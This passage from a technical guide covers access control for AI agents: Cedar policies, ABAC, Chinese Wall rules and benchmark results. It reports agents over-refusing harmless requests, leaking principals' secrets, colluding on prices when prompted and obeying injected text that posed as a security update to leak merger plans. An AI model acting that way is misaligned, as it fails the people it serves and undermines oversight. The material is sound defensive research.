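Cloudflare doesn't think anyone can build a complete solution today. Existing standards can record who delegated a task to whom, but they don't track the rights attached to each piece of information as an agent retrieves it, mixes it with other material, writes an answer and stores it. A system could label every item and compare the labels with the rights of the person asking, both before data enters the model's context and before an answer leaves it. But if each answer inherits the labels of everything the run has read, as in Fides, Bob will often get no answer.

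For now, Cloudflare suggests either limiting a shared agent to what everyone may see or isolating the work for each person. In *Harness-MU*, Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) tested one way to isolate the work. Ordinary code first looks up what each user may see. Each user then gets a separate model run with only their own context and the material everyone shares, and another program scans each reply for protected items before sending it. With four models, the system preserved privacy against all of Muses-Bench's access-control attacks. Utility scores also rose by 0.28 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, probably because the model no longer had to decide whom to refuse.

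The final scan looks for listed words and strings, so it could miss a paraphrase. Separate runs protect better, because a run can't paraphrase something it never received. They work well for the manufacturer's payroll questions, but they don't help when the answer Bob needs depends on something only Alice may read. In that case, a person has to decide how much to share.

### Dealing with a counterparty

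Models usually learn to help whoever they are talking to, and in a negotiation that can mean helping the counterparty.

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, created PrincipalBench, a set of 75 test conversations, to measure this. In one, the agent is selling a used car for 15,000 dollars, and the owner would secretly accept 12,000. The benchmark covers six kinds of failure:

- revealing a secret, such as the minimum price;
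- giving in to pressure, for example by accepting 11,500 dollars because the buyer threatens to leave;
- weakening the principal's position with hints, such as saying the owner seems eager to sell;
- putting a secret or concession into a document, such as the advertisement for the car;
- exposing a third party, such as a witness who asked to stay anonymous;
- refusing a harmless request, such as summarizing the owner's own notes.

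Without the last category, an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Li and Shi compared 13 models on 36 of the 75 items, using three versions of the instructions and repeating the tests five times. They counted a conversation as harmful if it contained any failure, including an unnecessary refusal.

| Models | Harmful conversations | Over-refusals | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, including Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.5–19.5% | 14% | 12% |
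| GLM-4.6 | 46.0% | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B | 53.6–75.3% | 67% | 3% |

The items came from a set with many harmless requests, which penalizes models that refuse a lot. But the division also appeared on 24 newer items with a more even mix, where the models that had done well failed at most 24% of the time and those that over-refused failed at least 76%. The better group also leaked more often on these items, in 18% of conversations. A low overall failure rate can hide a serious leak rate, so a company choosing a negotiator should look at leaks and refusals separately.

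Li and Shi tried to improve the models with a prompt containing seven rules, such as treating the other party as an adversarial stranger. The prompt cut Qwen3-32B's failures from 25% to 12% in one set of runs but made the over-refusing models worse. It also sometimes led the agent to treat its own principal as the stranger. In 12 conversations designed to test for this, the agent wrongly refused the principal 9 times. Tagging each message to show whether the agent was talking to its principal reduced the wrongful refusals to 3. A company's software can usually identify which channel a message came from, so it can add such a tag with little effort.

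### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Li and Shi also trained smaller models to be more loyal, and concluded that a structural limit links leaking and over-refusing, so that reducing one increases the other. Newer results cast some doubt on this. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models against an opponent that sees only the agent's replies and tries to work out the principal's secrets. The agent earns a reward for progress on its task and loses some of it for each secret the opponent recovers. The table shows results on their own benchmark. The leakage score gives more weight to more damaging secrets.

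| Model | Task progress | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.8% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.0% | 19.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 58.1% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 62.8% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 52.5% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 59.5% | 19.0% |

After training, both small models leaked less and made more progress. False or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1% of sampled replies, at similar rates before and after training, so the models didn't improve by lying more.

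Huang and colleagues also ran their trained Qwen3-4B on PrincipalBench. It leaked in 10.2% of conversations and over-refused in 11.1%, compared with 12.0% and 29.6% for a larger Qwen model that Li and Shi had trained. Almost all of the improvement is in refusals. One of Li and Shi's Llama models leaked less often than the Qwen3-4B, in 6.5% of conversations, but over-refused more often, in 13.9%. Training can clearly reduce both failures in a model that starts out poor, but a trade-off may remain among the best models.

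Counterparties can also mislead an agent. When Huang and colleagues added manipulative material such as invented endorsements, Claude Opus 4.8 still chose the right option 87.9% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.1%.

Tests of more recent models show similar problems. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked with other agents, often on behalf of different principals. The models included Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. Buyers' agents routinely told sellers about their private spending policies. No agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. In one dispute over a service failure, the two sides agreed on a $24,000 credit and passed all ten outcome checks, even though the vendor's agent had revealed confidential details about the cause. The study identifies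 which failures occur but doesn't estimate how often.

Even the lowest of these leak rates is too high for the manufacturer to risk revealing its top price in the negotiation, which is another reason to keep that number out of the run. Ordinary software can check a supplier's claims about past orders or agreed terms against the company's own records. Hints and needless concessions are harder to prevent because no fixed rule can recognize every sentence that makes a buyer sound desperate, so the company has to rely on testing the model and reviewing the agreement before it becomes binding.

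### Telling the right things to the right people

A disclosure can be wrong even when the recipient is not an adversary. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. The theory describes each flow by the person the information concerns, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which the sender passes it on. For example, an employee's medical note may properly go to human resources but not into a project update.

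*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applied this theory to office work. In each of its 125 scenarios, an agent retrieves a mix of essential and sensitive information, usually four items of each, and then has to write to someone. A violation means the agent disclosed at least one sensitive item. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3 (listed as Grok-4 in the paper's appendix). DeepSeek-R1 passed on only 53% of the essential information, which makes its low violation rate less impressive. GPT-5 passed on 93% and had a violation rate of 27.8%.

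The rates depended on who would receive the message. The first column of figures below is a simple average across the nine models.

| Direction of communication | Violations, nine models | Violations, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Upward, to superiors | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Lateral, to peers | 36.0% | 41.7% |
| Diagonal, across the organization | 29.6% | 20.8% |
| External | 23.0% | 16.7% |
| Downward, to staff | 21.2% | 24.0% |

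Each direction has only 25 scenarios, so the figures for a single model are rough, but Fu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between upward and downward messages. The models were generally more careful with outsiders than with the user's superiors and peers, so a company that checks only outgoing email would miss many violations.

The absolute violation rates may be too high. A language model judged whether each item had been disclosed, and its judgments matched people's 83% to 91% of the time. One mistaken flag among four items counts as a violation, so a judge that wrongly flagged 3% of items would produce false violations in 11% of scenarios even if the agent disclosed nothing.

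GPT-5's violation rate nearly doubled when users made ordinary requests that listed information sources for the agent to use, without first removing sensitive ones. Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information reduced the violation rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but the share of essential information it conveyed also fell, from 93% to 81%.

The models tested in CI-Work date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The Muses-Bench results for Claude Sonnet 5 suggest that the problem persists, although agents in that benchmark are told explicitly who may see what, while agents in CI-Work have to infer it. Longer conversations also increased leakage in *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026), where it rose as much as threefold when pairs of agents talked for six turns instead of one. That study tested only Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models.

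A company can reduce these leaks by choosing what a run may retrieve according to who will read the result. If the manufacturer's model is writing a weekly report for a director, it needs the production figures but not the team's private messages. When a document contains both essential and sensitive information, someone has to separate the two first or check the report before it goes out.

### Clients who compete with one another

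A consultant who has read one oil company's confidential plans shouldn't go on to read its competitor's. Financial firms call the barrier between such clients a Chinese Wall, and David Brewer and Michael Nash turned it into a formal access rule in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989). Their rule puts each company's confidential information in its own dataset and groups competing companies into conflict classes. A person may read a document if at least one of these conditions is true:

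- it belongs to a company whose data the person has already read;
- it belongs to a conflict class in which the person has read nothing so far.

A new consultant can therefore start with either oil company, but after reading one company's data, they can't read the other's. Under a second rule, a person may write to a company's dataset only if they are allowed to read it and haven't read confidential data from any other company.

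Suppose an accounting firm uses one model for a manufacturer, its main rival and a bank that lends to both. The firm applies the rules to each run separately.

| Step | Run | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Read the manufacturer's ledger | Allowed, since run A has read nothing yet |
| 2 | A | Read the rival's ledger | Refused, since the two companies compete |
| 3 | A | Read the bank's loan file | Allowed, since the bank is in another conflict class |
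| 4 | A | Write a note in the bank's loan file | Refused, since run A has read the manufacturer's ledger |
| 5 | B | Read the rival's ledger | Allowed, since run B has read nothing yet |
| 6 | B | Read the bank's loan file | Allowed |

If run A could write its note in step 4, run B would find it in step 6, and information about the manufacturer could reach its rival through the bank's file. The writing rule prevents this, but it also stops run A from writing to the manufacturer's files after step 3, because run A has by then read the bank's. The firm will usually do best to give each run only one client's data.

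With human consultants, the wall has to follow the person, because people remember what they read. If the firm applied the same logic to the model's weights, one job for the manufacturer would bar the model from ever working for the rival. That would be unnecessary, because using a model doesn't change its weights. What a run has read stays in its context, and the context can disappear when the run ends. The wall therefore has to separate runs and everything that outlasts them:

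- **Memory.** Saved notes, conversation histories and search indexes need a separate store for each client, or labels that the system checks before every read.
- **Cached answers.** An answer based on the manufacturer's data must not come back when the rival asks a similar question.
- **Cached computation.** AI providers often store partly processed text so they don't have to process it again. If clients share that store, an unusually fast response could reveal that another client recently submitted the same text.
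- **Training.** If the firm fine-tunes the model on the manufacturer's records, the weights themselves may contain confidential information. The rival's runs then need a copy without that training.

Even if no information passes between the two clients, they effectively have the same negotiator. A rival with access to the same model could practice against it and learn which arguments make it concede, without seeing any of the manufacturer's data. The firm could reduce this risk by giving the model different instructions for each client and setting the limits of each negotiation outside the model. Identical models might also coordinate prices when they work for competing buyers. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' market simulations, some models colluded in nearly every market when their prompts encouraged it, but none did so otherwise.

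The manufacturer may also need a wall within its own purchasing department. If two suppliers bid for the same contract, the run negotiating with one shouldn't have access to the other's confidential offer. Someone still has to compare the offers, which Brewer and Nash's reading rule would forbid. A separate run can do this if it has no contact with either supplier and reports only to the purchasing department, which is entitled to see both offers.

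## Writing trust assignments as policy

A new employee could probably follow the rule "support may refund small amounts to genuine customers", but software needs a figure for "small" and a way to recognize a genuine customer. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, call a rule written for people a natural language policy and the version a machine can apply a digital policy. Their guide, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains how to build digital policies from attributes, which are recorded facts about a request.

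### From roles to attributes

Many systems give each file a list of the people who may open it. Owners often forget to remove names, so users accumulate privileges. Role-based control is easier to manage. It attaches permissions to roles, such as manager or analyst, and administrators assign people to those roles.

Roles work badly when a decision depends on several facts. Whether the manufacturer's model may send a message depends on its task, the most sensitive data it has read and who will receive it. With four tasks, three data labels and three kinds of recipient, the company could need 36 roles, and a fourth label would raise the number to 48. Hu and colleagues call this "role explosion".

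Attribute-based access control (ABAC) decides each request when it arrives, by testing attributes of the requester, the resource and the circumstances against written rules. In the NIST guide's example, nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view the records of heart patients. When the hospital hires another nurse practitioner, it records the person's job and department and doesn't have to edit the rule or the patients' files. This suits AI agents because a run may last only a few minutes, and nobody could add it to an access list in time. Access lists and roles are special cases of ABAC that use only the requester's identity or role.

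Relationship-based control decides by connections instead, such as whether the requester belongs to a team that the document's owner has shared it with.

### A refund request, step by step

The Extensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) is a policy language whose architecture splits each decision among separate components. Suppose a customer complains about a bent bracket, and the manufacturer's model proposes a $40 refund on order 1182.

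1. The policy enforcement point, which sits between the model and the payment service, holds the call and asks for a decision.
2. A context handler puts the request into a standard form and coordinates the collection of the attributes that the rules need.
3. Policy information points supply the attributes. The scheduling system provides the run's task, the order database provides the name of the customer who placed order 1182, and the messaging system identifies the customer in the conversation.
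4. The policy decision point applies the rules. Someone at the company has already written and tested them through a policy administration point.
5. The enforcement point passes the refund to the payment service or sends a refusal back to the model.

The model contributes only the proposal. Different departments can maintain different attributes, such as a security office for clearances and human resources for names. The context handler can fetch attributes early or keep copies to save time. This is risky for an AI run, which may have opened a confidential file since the handler last checked.

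### How to read a Cedar policy

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, designed to be fast and easy to analyze. A Cedar request has four parts:

- the principal, which in Cedar means whoever makes the request, here the run;
- the action, such as issuing a refund;
- the resource, such as an order;
- the context, which holds other facts about the request, such as the time or the amount.

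Each policy begins with `permit` or `forbid` and states which principals, actions and resources it covers. It can add a `when` condition, which must be true for the policy to match, and an `unless` condition, which must be false.

According to Cedar's documentation, Cedar denies any request that no `permit` matches, and a single matching `forbid` overrides every `permit`. The order of the policies therefore doesn't affect the decision.

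### Policies for the four workflows

The policies below cover one important action in each of the manufacturer's workflows. They use the run's task, the strictest label on anything the run has read, and the counterparty (here, whoever will receive the result).

```
// Reconciliation may propose ledger corrections.
permit (
  principal is Run,
  action == Action::"proposeCorrection",
  resource == Ledger::"general"
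)
when { principal.task == "reconciliation" };

// Support may refund a customer's own order, up to $50.
permit (
  principal is Run,
  action == Action::"issueRefund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  principal.task == "support" &&
  context.counterparty == resource.customer &&
  context.amount <= 50
};

// Code runs may propose changes to the billing software.
permit (
  principal is Run,
  action == Action::"proposeChange",
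  resource == Repository::"billing"
)
when { principal.task == "code" };

// Negotiation may make offers up to the top price.
permit (
  principal is Run,
  action == Action::"sendOffer",
  resource is Contract
)
when {
  principal.task == "negotiation" &&
  context.counterparty == resource.supplier &&
  context.amount <= resource.topPrice
};

// After reading confidential data, deal only with employees.
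forbid (principal, action, resource)
when { context.label == "confidential" }
unless { context.counterparty.isEmployee };
```

Only the decision point needs the top price. The last policy still lets a reconciliation run propose a correction after reading the confidential ledger, because the proposal goes to a clerk.

Consider three requests:

| | Refund | Offer | Package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Support | Negotiation | Code |
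| Action | Refund $40 on order 1182 | Offer a price below the maximum | Publish a software package |
| Strictest label read | Internal | Confidential | Internal |
| Counterparty | The customer who placed the order | The contract's supplier | The public |
| Matching `permit` | Refund policy | Offer policy | None |
| Matching `forbid` | None | Confidential data policy | None |
| Decision | Allow | Deny | Deny |

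The refund satisfies all three conditions in its policy. A negotiation run may normally make such an offer, but this run has opened a confidential memo, so the `forbid` overrides the `permit`. Cedar denies the request to publish a package because no rule allows it, even though no rule forbids it.

This policy set has a dangerous flaw. When a condition refers to an attribute that is missing from the request, Cedar treats the policy as not matching. That is safe for a `permit`, but it switches off a `forbid`. If a software fault left the label out of the second request, the offer would go through. The company can close this gap with one more policy:

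```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
unless { context has label && context has counterparty };
```

Cedar also has a validator that checks policies against a declared list of attributes. It catches policies that use an optional attribute without first testing whether it is present.

### Where Amazon places the check

Bedrock AgentCore is Amazon's service for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced Cedar-based controls for it in March 2026. These controls apply at a gateway between the agent and its tools. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the gateway evaluates each request outside the agent's code before allowing access to a tool.

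Once a company attaches a policy engine, the gateway blocks every call that no policy permits. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the list of tools the gateway gives the agent also omits any that the policies would always deny. The model is then less likely to try them.

The gateway can check only the traffic that passes through it, so the company has to close other routes, such as a direct connection from a code run's terminal to the payment service.

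Other products are taking a similar approach. NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for OpenShell, its software for isolating agents. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) lists among the reasons that Cedar policies can be compared reliably and that Cedar is an open standard. AWS's Greenlight service uses automated reasoning to block tool calls that break a company's rules, as *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in December.

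Keeping the rules in a separate language puts them out of reach of injected instructions and also makes them easier to apply consistently and audit. Cedar always makes the same decision when the request, policies and recorded facts are the same, whereas a language model acting as a checker might not. An auditor can read the rules in one place instead of searching through application code, and software can check them for contradictions. AgentCore also logs each decision. Hu and colleagues caution that attribute-based decisions can weaken accountability if the logs don't link each request to a particular user, so the manufacturer should record the run and the person behind it as well as the attributes.

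A decision can be consistent and still be wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example where one user may process refunds of "$500 or less". The policy for this rule tests whether the amount is below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The mistake is harmless here, but it shows how easily a policy can differ from the sentence it is meant to implement.

### Who supplies the attributes

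A rule is only as reliable as the information it uses. If the model reports its own purpose or decides how sensitive its data is, the rule depends on the system it is supposed to control. For example, if the model could label a support run as a negotiation run, it could start making offers to suppliers.

AWS illustrates the difference with a policy on bulk discounts. Platinum customers get the discount if they order at least 50 items, except on limited editions and seasonal specials. The customer's tier comes from a signed login token, so the model can't alter it. The quantity and product types come from the model's tool call. AWS considers this safe because the policy accepts only permitted values.

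That reasoning works for an input that determines what the tool does, but not for one that only describes the world. If the model requests a $40 refund, the payment service pays $40, so understating the amount would only reduce the refund. Another policy in the same AWS article forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but it takes that date from the tool call. If the model gives last week's date for a year-old order, the refund passes this check, and only a further check in the refund tool could stop it. This could happen without malice if the model copied a false date from the customer's message.

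The manufacturer could get its attributes from these sources:

| Attribute | Better source | Source to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| The run's task | The queue or schedule that started the run | The model's account of what it is doing |
| Sensitivity of the data | Labels that other software collects as the run reads | The model's opinion of a document |
| Counterparty | The address the message will go to, looked up in company records | A name mentioned in the conversation |
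| Order date | The order database | The date in the tool call |

The task should come from where a run starts rather than from a classifier that reads the request, since pasted text can mislead the classifier. For example, a run that starts from the support queue can get the task "support" whatever the customer writes.

Records outside the model can be wrong too. In an example from Cedar's documentation, a user called Jane leaves a company, and a new employee who receives her identifier inherits everything the old policies allowed her. Documents can also have the wrong labels, or someone may alter a label to get access. Hu and colleagues suggest binding labels to documents cryptographically so that the system can detect changes, but this can't show whether the original label was right.

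They also describe "metaattributes", which are facts about an attribute, such as who supplied it, how recent it is and how often anyone verifies it. The manufacturer could refuse to make a payment if nobody had confirmed the supplier's bank details within the past year. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) treats uncertainty more directly by assigning probabilities to the initial facts, then following the agent's actions to estimate how likely the resulting data is to be sensitive. This allows for imperfect labels, but someone still has to choose the initial probabilities.

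### Do relationships matter more than attributes?

AuthZed, a company that sells relationship-based access control, argues that relationships matter more than attributes. Much office work fits this view, because whether someone may read a document often depends on who owns it, which team the owner has shared it with, and which smaller teams belong to that team. A company that copied these connections into separate attributes would have to update many records whenever someone changed teams.

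Cedar can express many of these relationships. The policies above already contain two, because a refund has to go to the customer who placed the order and an offer has to go to the contract's supplier. Cedar can also follow membership through nested groups. For example, the manufacturer could add this condition to the offer policy:

```
principal.startedBy in Team::"purchasing"
```

The condition is true if the person who started the run belongs to purchasing or any team within it. It helps enforce the authority ceiling.

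Cutler and colleagues rewrote two example applications from OpenFGA, a relationship-based language, in Cedar. On those applications and a third, Cedar made decisions about 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA. Cedar's own developers ran the comparison on randomly generated data, so a company's results could differ, but Cedar's flexibility doesn't seem to make its decisions slow.

Cedar needs the application to supply the relevant relationships, so a company with millions of shared documents may prefer a service built to store and search them. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* that Google's relationship-based system, Zanzibar, is optimized for fairly stable relationships. An agent's history changes with every step, so a system like Zanzibar is a poor fit for rules about what a run has read. Limits on amounts don't translate naturally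 into relationships either. The manufacturer needs both kinds of fact, and Cedar lets it combine them in one rule.

### Rules that depend on earlier events

Cedar evaluates standard policies against only the current request. The manufacturer's policies can still depend on what the run has already read, because other software tracks this and sends the result as a label.

AWS has also developed Dogwood, an open-source language that builds on Cedar and lets rules refer to earlier events in a session. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes how AgentCore uses it. One sample rule from AWS allows a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent looked up within the past hour. This stops the agent from transferring money to an account number it made up. An injected message could still tell the agent to look up the attacker's account first, so the lookup tool also has to refuse accounts the customer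 has no connection with.

Dogwood rules can also require an approval before a transfer, limit how often an action occurs, or keep a running total within a budget. They apply within one session, but the manufacturer's $200 daily refund limit covers many conversations, so a counter outside the session would have to supply the day's total as an attribute.

Rules that depend on past events are harder to run and check. InfoQ (2026) reports that the system has to store those events, that decisions can take longer as the log grows, and that Cedar's automated analysis doesn't work on these conditions. Simultaneous actions can also cause problems. If $50 remains in a refund budget and the model requests two $40 refunds at once, both could pass before the system records either one. AgentCore has a mode that only logs what a rule would have decided, so a company can look for such problems before enforcing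 the rule.

### Following information through several agents

Some rules have to keep applying to information as it passes from one tool or agent to another. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a system built for this purpose. SEAgent adds mandatory access control to attribute-based access control (ABAC), so the system enforces its rules on every agent and no agent can waive them.

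SEAgent gives each tool five attributes:

- whether it acts on local data, an outside service or a physical device;
- whether it reads, writes or executes something;
- how serious its effects could be;
- whether its output is trusted;
- whether its output is private.

SEAgent gives each agent an attribute for trustworthiness and each database attributes for trustworthiness and privacy. As the agents work, it builds a graph of how information moves between them. A rule specifies a path through this graph and the attributes of the tools, agents or databases along it. For example, one rule blocks a tool from making a moderately or highly sensitive change if the path to that tool starts at an unchecked outside source.

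Ji and colleagues use a smart home example to show why the whole path matters. A user installs a web browser agent from an unknown developer, and that agent asks the trusted smart lock agent to open the front door. A check on the lock agent alone would allow this, because the lock agent has permission to open the door. This is another case of the confused deputy problem. SEAgent blocks the action because the path begins with the unverified browser agent.

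Palumbo and colleagues' system, PCAS, also keeps a graph of which messages and tool results influenced each action. Its rules use a language based on Datalog, a simple logic language that derives new facts from recorded ones. These two rules, with simplified variable names, define what it means for one event to depend on another:

```
Depends(x, y) :- Edge(y, x).
Depends(x, z) :- Depends(x, y), Edge(z, y).
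```

The part to the left of `:-` is true if everything to its right is true. `Edge(y, x)` means that y directly influenced x. The first rule covers direct influence, and the second extends it through any number of steps. If a supplier's email influenced a summary and the summary influenced a payment, the payment depends on the email.

PCAS's "policy compiler" adds a check to an existing agent system so that every action must satisfy the rules before it takes effect. As in Cedar, an action needs a rule that allows it, and a rule that denies it overrides any that allow it. A refusal can include an explanation so the model can look for a permitted alternative. One of the tested rules guards against Willison's lethal trifecta by blocking an email to an outsider if the run depends on both untrusted and sensitive data.

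Cedar has no general way to write the recursive `Depends` rule. A company can still use Cedar if other software traces the dependencies and supplies the result as an attribute, as happens with the label in the manufacturer's policies.

### What the tests of SEAgent and PCAS found

| | SEAgent | PCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | Injected instructions in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent; one confused deputy case | One injected instruction, tried five times under each of three sets of rules |
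| Successful attacks without the system | 39.1% on AgentDojo; 7% to 80% on InjecAgent, depending on the type | 5 of 5 |
| Successful attacks with the system | 0% | 0 of 15 |
| False alarms | None in tasks with one or two tools; 5.1% in tasks with three or more | None |
| Added time | 3 to 6 milliseconds for policy checks | About 20% on customer service tasks |

The zero results for SEAgent come from many more attacks than those for PCAS, but they depend on correct labels. A language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule matches, whereas Cedar denies such actions by default. If the manufacturer added a payment tool and mistakenly labeled it low-sensitivity, the main rule would no longer protect that tool.

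Ji and colleagues measured false alarms on a different benchmark, API-Bank. They observed two, both when an agent read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. They suggest labeling the Wikipedia tool as trusted. This would remove the false alarms but also expose the agent to attacks, since almost anyone can edit Wikipedia.

The rule against untrusted information also blocks some actions that users want. In another of Ji and colleagues' examples, a homeowner asks an agent to grant access to a daughter whose ID is in a recent message. If the messages are labeled untrusted, SEAgent will refuse whether or not the ID is genuine. Many AgentDojo tasks require an agent to read outside text and then act on it, so false alarms would probably be more common there than on API-Bank.

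SEAgent's memory component reduced performance more than its policy checks did. The system clears its graph and the agents' context after each user request, so that an old web search doesn't block an unrelated action later. The memory component then restores the earlier material it selects as relevant. With this component on, the agent used about a third more text, and each task took 3.1 to 5.8 seconds instead of about 2. The share of correct tool calls fell from 73.0% to 68.3% overall, which Ji and colleagues describe as modest. In tasks with two tools, it fell from 74.4% to 50.0%, so a company whose tasks often combine two tools would have reason to worry.

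The attack test of PCAS mainly shows that instructions can fail completely where a rule succeeds. The unprotected agent, which used the small model GPT-4.1 mini, had instructions not to leak data. Injected text presented as an authorized security update still got it to send secret merger plans to an outsider in all five trials. With PCAS, the agent never sent the plans, and it completed its legitimate task of emailing a report to a colleague every time. A single attack can't show how often the rules would miss something, though the rules don't depend on how persuasive the text is.

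Palumbo and colleagues also tested PCAS on customer service, using Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They chose six tasks that tend to make agents break rules, such as handling a customer who keeps asking to cancel a flight for a reason the airline doesn't accept. Without PCAS, the agents had about 2,000 words of written policy and passed 43 of 90 trials. With PCAS, they passed 84, even though they had no written policy and learned the rules only from refusals. The average cost fell by 3.3% because the shorter instructions saved more than the extra attempts after refusals added.

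The share of tasks that the agents completed correctly rose from 48% to 93%. Palumbo and colleagues call this a rise in compliance, but enforcement prevented every violation of the coded rules, and the six remaining failures were other mistakes. The improvement would probably be smaller on ordinary requests, because the researchers selected tasks that invite violations. GPT-5.2 did worse on one flight-booking task, passing two of five trials instead of four. Five trials are too few to tell whether losing the written policy caused this.

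The airline rules also show that a system that tracks dependencies still needs a reliable source for its attributes. PCAS takes the reason for a cancellation from what the customer says in the conversation. This catches customers who give an unacceptable reason and then rephrase it, but not those who lie from the beginning. To catch those lies, the airline would need independent evidence, such as a doctor's note.

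People also have to translate the written policy into rules correctly. Palumbo and colleagues wrote their Datalog rules with help from Claude Code and reviewed them by hand. PCAS guarantees that agents follow those rules if every action passes through the check, but it cannot detect a policy requirement that the rule writers misunderstood or left out.

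## Keeping assignments consistent across workflows

Someone who writes rules for one workflow can easily miss how those rules affect the others. At the manufacturer, the support manager sets refund limits, the security office labels documents, and purchasing decides what the AI may offer in a negotiation. Their rules have to fit together in four ways.

| Demand | How the manufacturer could fail it |
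|---|---|
| Rules don't contradict each other | Purchasing lets negotiation runs make offers, but a security rule blocks every offer |
| Rules treat like cases alike | A customer gets a $40 refund by chat and a refusal by email |
| Permitted workflows don't combine into a forbidden one | One workflow saves a note about the ledger, and another passes it on to a customer |
| Delegation never adds authority | A sub-agent makes a payment that the person who started the run couldn't make |

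None of these demands requires the same trust level everywhere. Reconciliation and support start at different levels because a wrong ledger correction does far more damage than a wrong refund. Once damage per failure is a stated reason for the difference, it has to count in every workflow. If a mistake in a code change does as much damage as a wrong ledger correction, that workflow needs equally strong evidence before the model may act alone. A workflow's name is not a sufficient reason, because any two workflows have different names and so the name could justify any difference.

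### Searching for a request that two policies decide differently

Cedar reaches one decision on every request because a `forbid` overrides a `permit`. A contradiction between policies therefore produces a decision somebody didn't want, often after an edit, rather than stopping the software.

Suppose the support manager wants to allow refunds of up to $100 when goods arrive damaged, and a colleague adds a line to the refund policy's condition:

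```
when {
  principal.task == "support" &&
  context.counterparty == resource.customer &&
  context.amount <= 50 ||
  resource.damaged && context.amount <= 100
};
```

Cedar groups `&&` before `||`, so the last line is a complete alternative to the three lines above it. Any run, in any workflow, may now refund anyone up to $100 on a damaged order. The manager's tests would probably pass, because support can refund $80 for a damaged bracket but not an undamaged one, and can't refund $120 for either.

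Cutler and colleagues built a tool that can catch this mistake. It translates Cedar policies into logical formulas in which the run, the order, the recipient and the amount are all unknowns. To find out whether an edit has widened access, the tool looks for a request r that the new policies permit and the old ones don't:

new(r) and not old(r).

It passes this formula to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. Trying every request would be impractical because Cedar stores whole numbers in 64 bits, so the amount alone has about 18 quintillion possible values.

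Let t mean that the task is support, c that the money goes to the customer who placed the order, d that the goods were damaged, and a the amount. Then

- old = t and c and a ≤ 50
- new = (t and c and a ≤ 50) or (d and a ≤ 100)

The solver might return a negotiation run that refunds $80 on a damaged order to a supplier, which exposes the mistake. But it might return a support run that refunds $80 to the right customer, which is exactly what the manager wanted. The company can avoid such answers by comparing the new policy with an outer limit instead of the old policy:

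- limit = t and c and a ≤ 100

The formula "new and not limit" simplifies to "d and a ≤ 100 and not (t and c)", so every request the solver returns is now a real mistake. Once the colleague puts parentheses around the two conditions on the amount, the solver proves that no such request remains. The solver could also reveal a different problem, such as a refund of minus $30, because the policy doesn't require a positive amount.

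*AutoCedar* (2026), which has a language model write Cedar policies, also relies on the fact that many requirements can themselves be written as policies. It fixes these requirements before the model starts writing, so the model can't adjust them to suit its answer.

Cutler and colleagues proved that the comparison finds a difference exactly when one exists, provided that the policies and records are well formed. On their example applications, translating and solving a question took an average of 75 milliseconds. Group membership was the difficult part because, without added rules, a solver might report an impossible request in which team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. A general rule against such loops would sometimes prevent the solver from ever reaching an answer, so the tool applies the rule only to the people, teams and resources that the policies mention.

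### What the comparison misses

The solver considers every possible request, including ones that never occur in practice. Suppose the security office labels all past contracts confidential. The manufacturer's policies stop any run that has read confidential data from dealing with outsiders. Negotiation runs always read past contracts, so no run could make an offer. The solver would not report a conflict, because the policies permit an offer from a run that has read nothing confidential. A person would have to notice that the company has no negotiation runs like that.

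A solver also can't check rules that nobody translated. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) translated a clinical agent's 56-point written policy into Cedar, but left out every point that required judging the content of a text. A solver could prove that two versions of the resulting policy set are equivalent even while the agent was breaking one of the missing rules.

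A smaller gap lies between Cedar's mathematical model and the software that makes the decisions. Cutler and colleagues gave both the same random inputs and compared the answers, which uncovered nearly two dozen bugs over the life of the project. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) points out that such testing moves trust to another component without removing it. For the manufacturer, a wrong label or a missing rule is much more likely to cause trouble than a bug in Cedar.

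### Treating like cases alike

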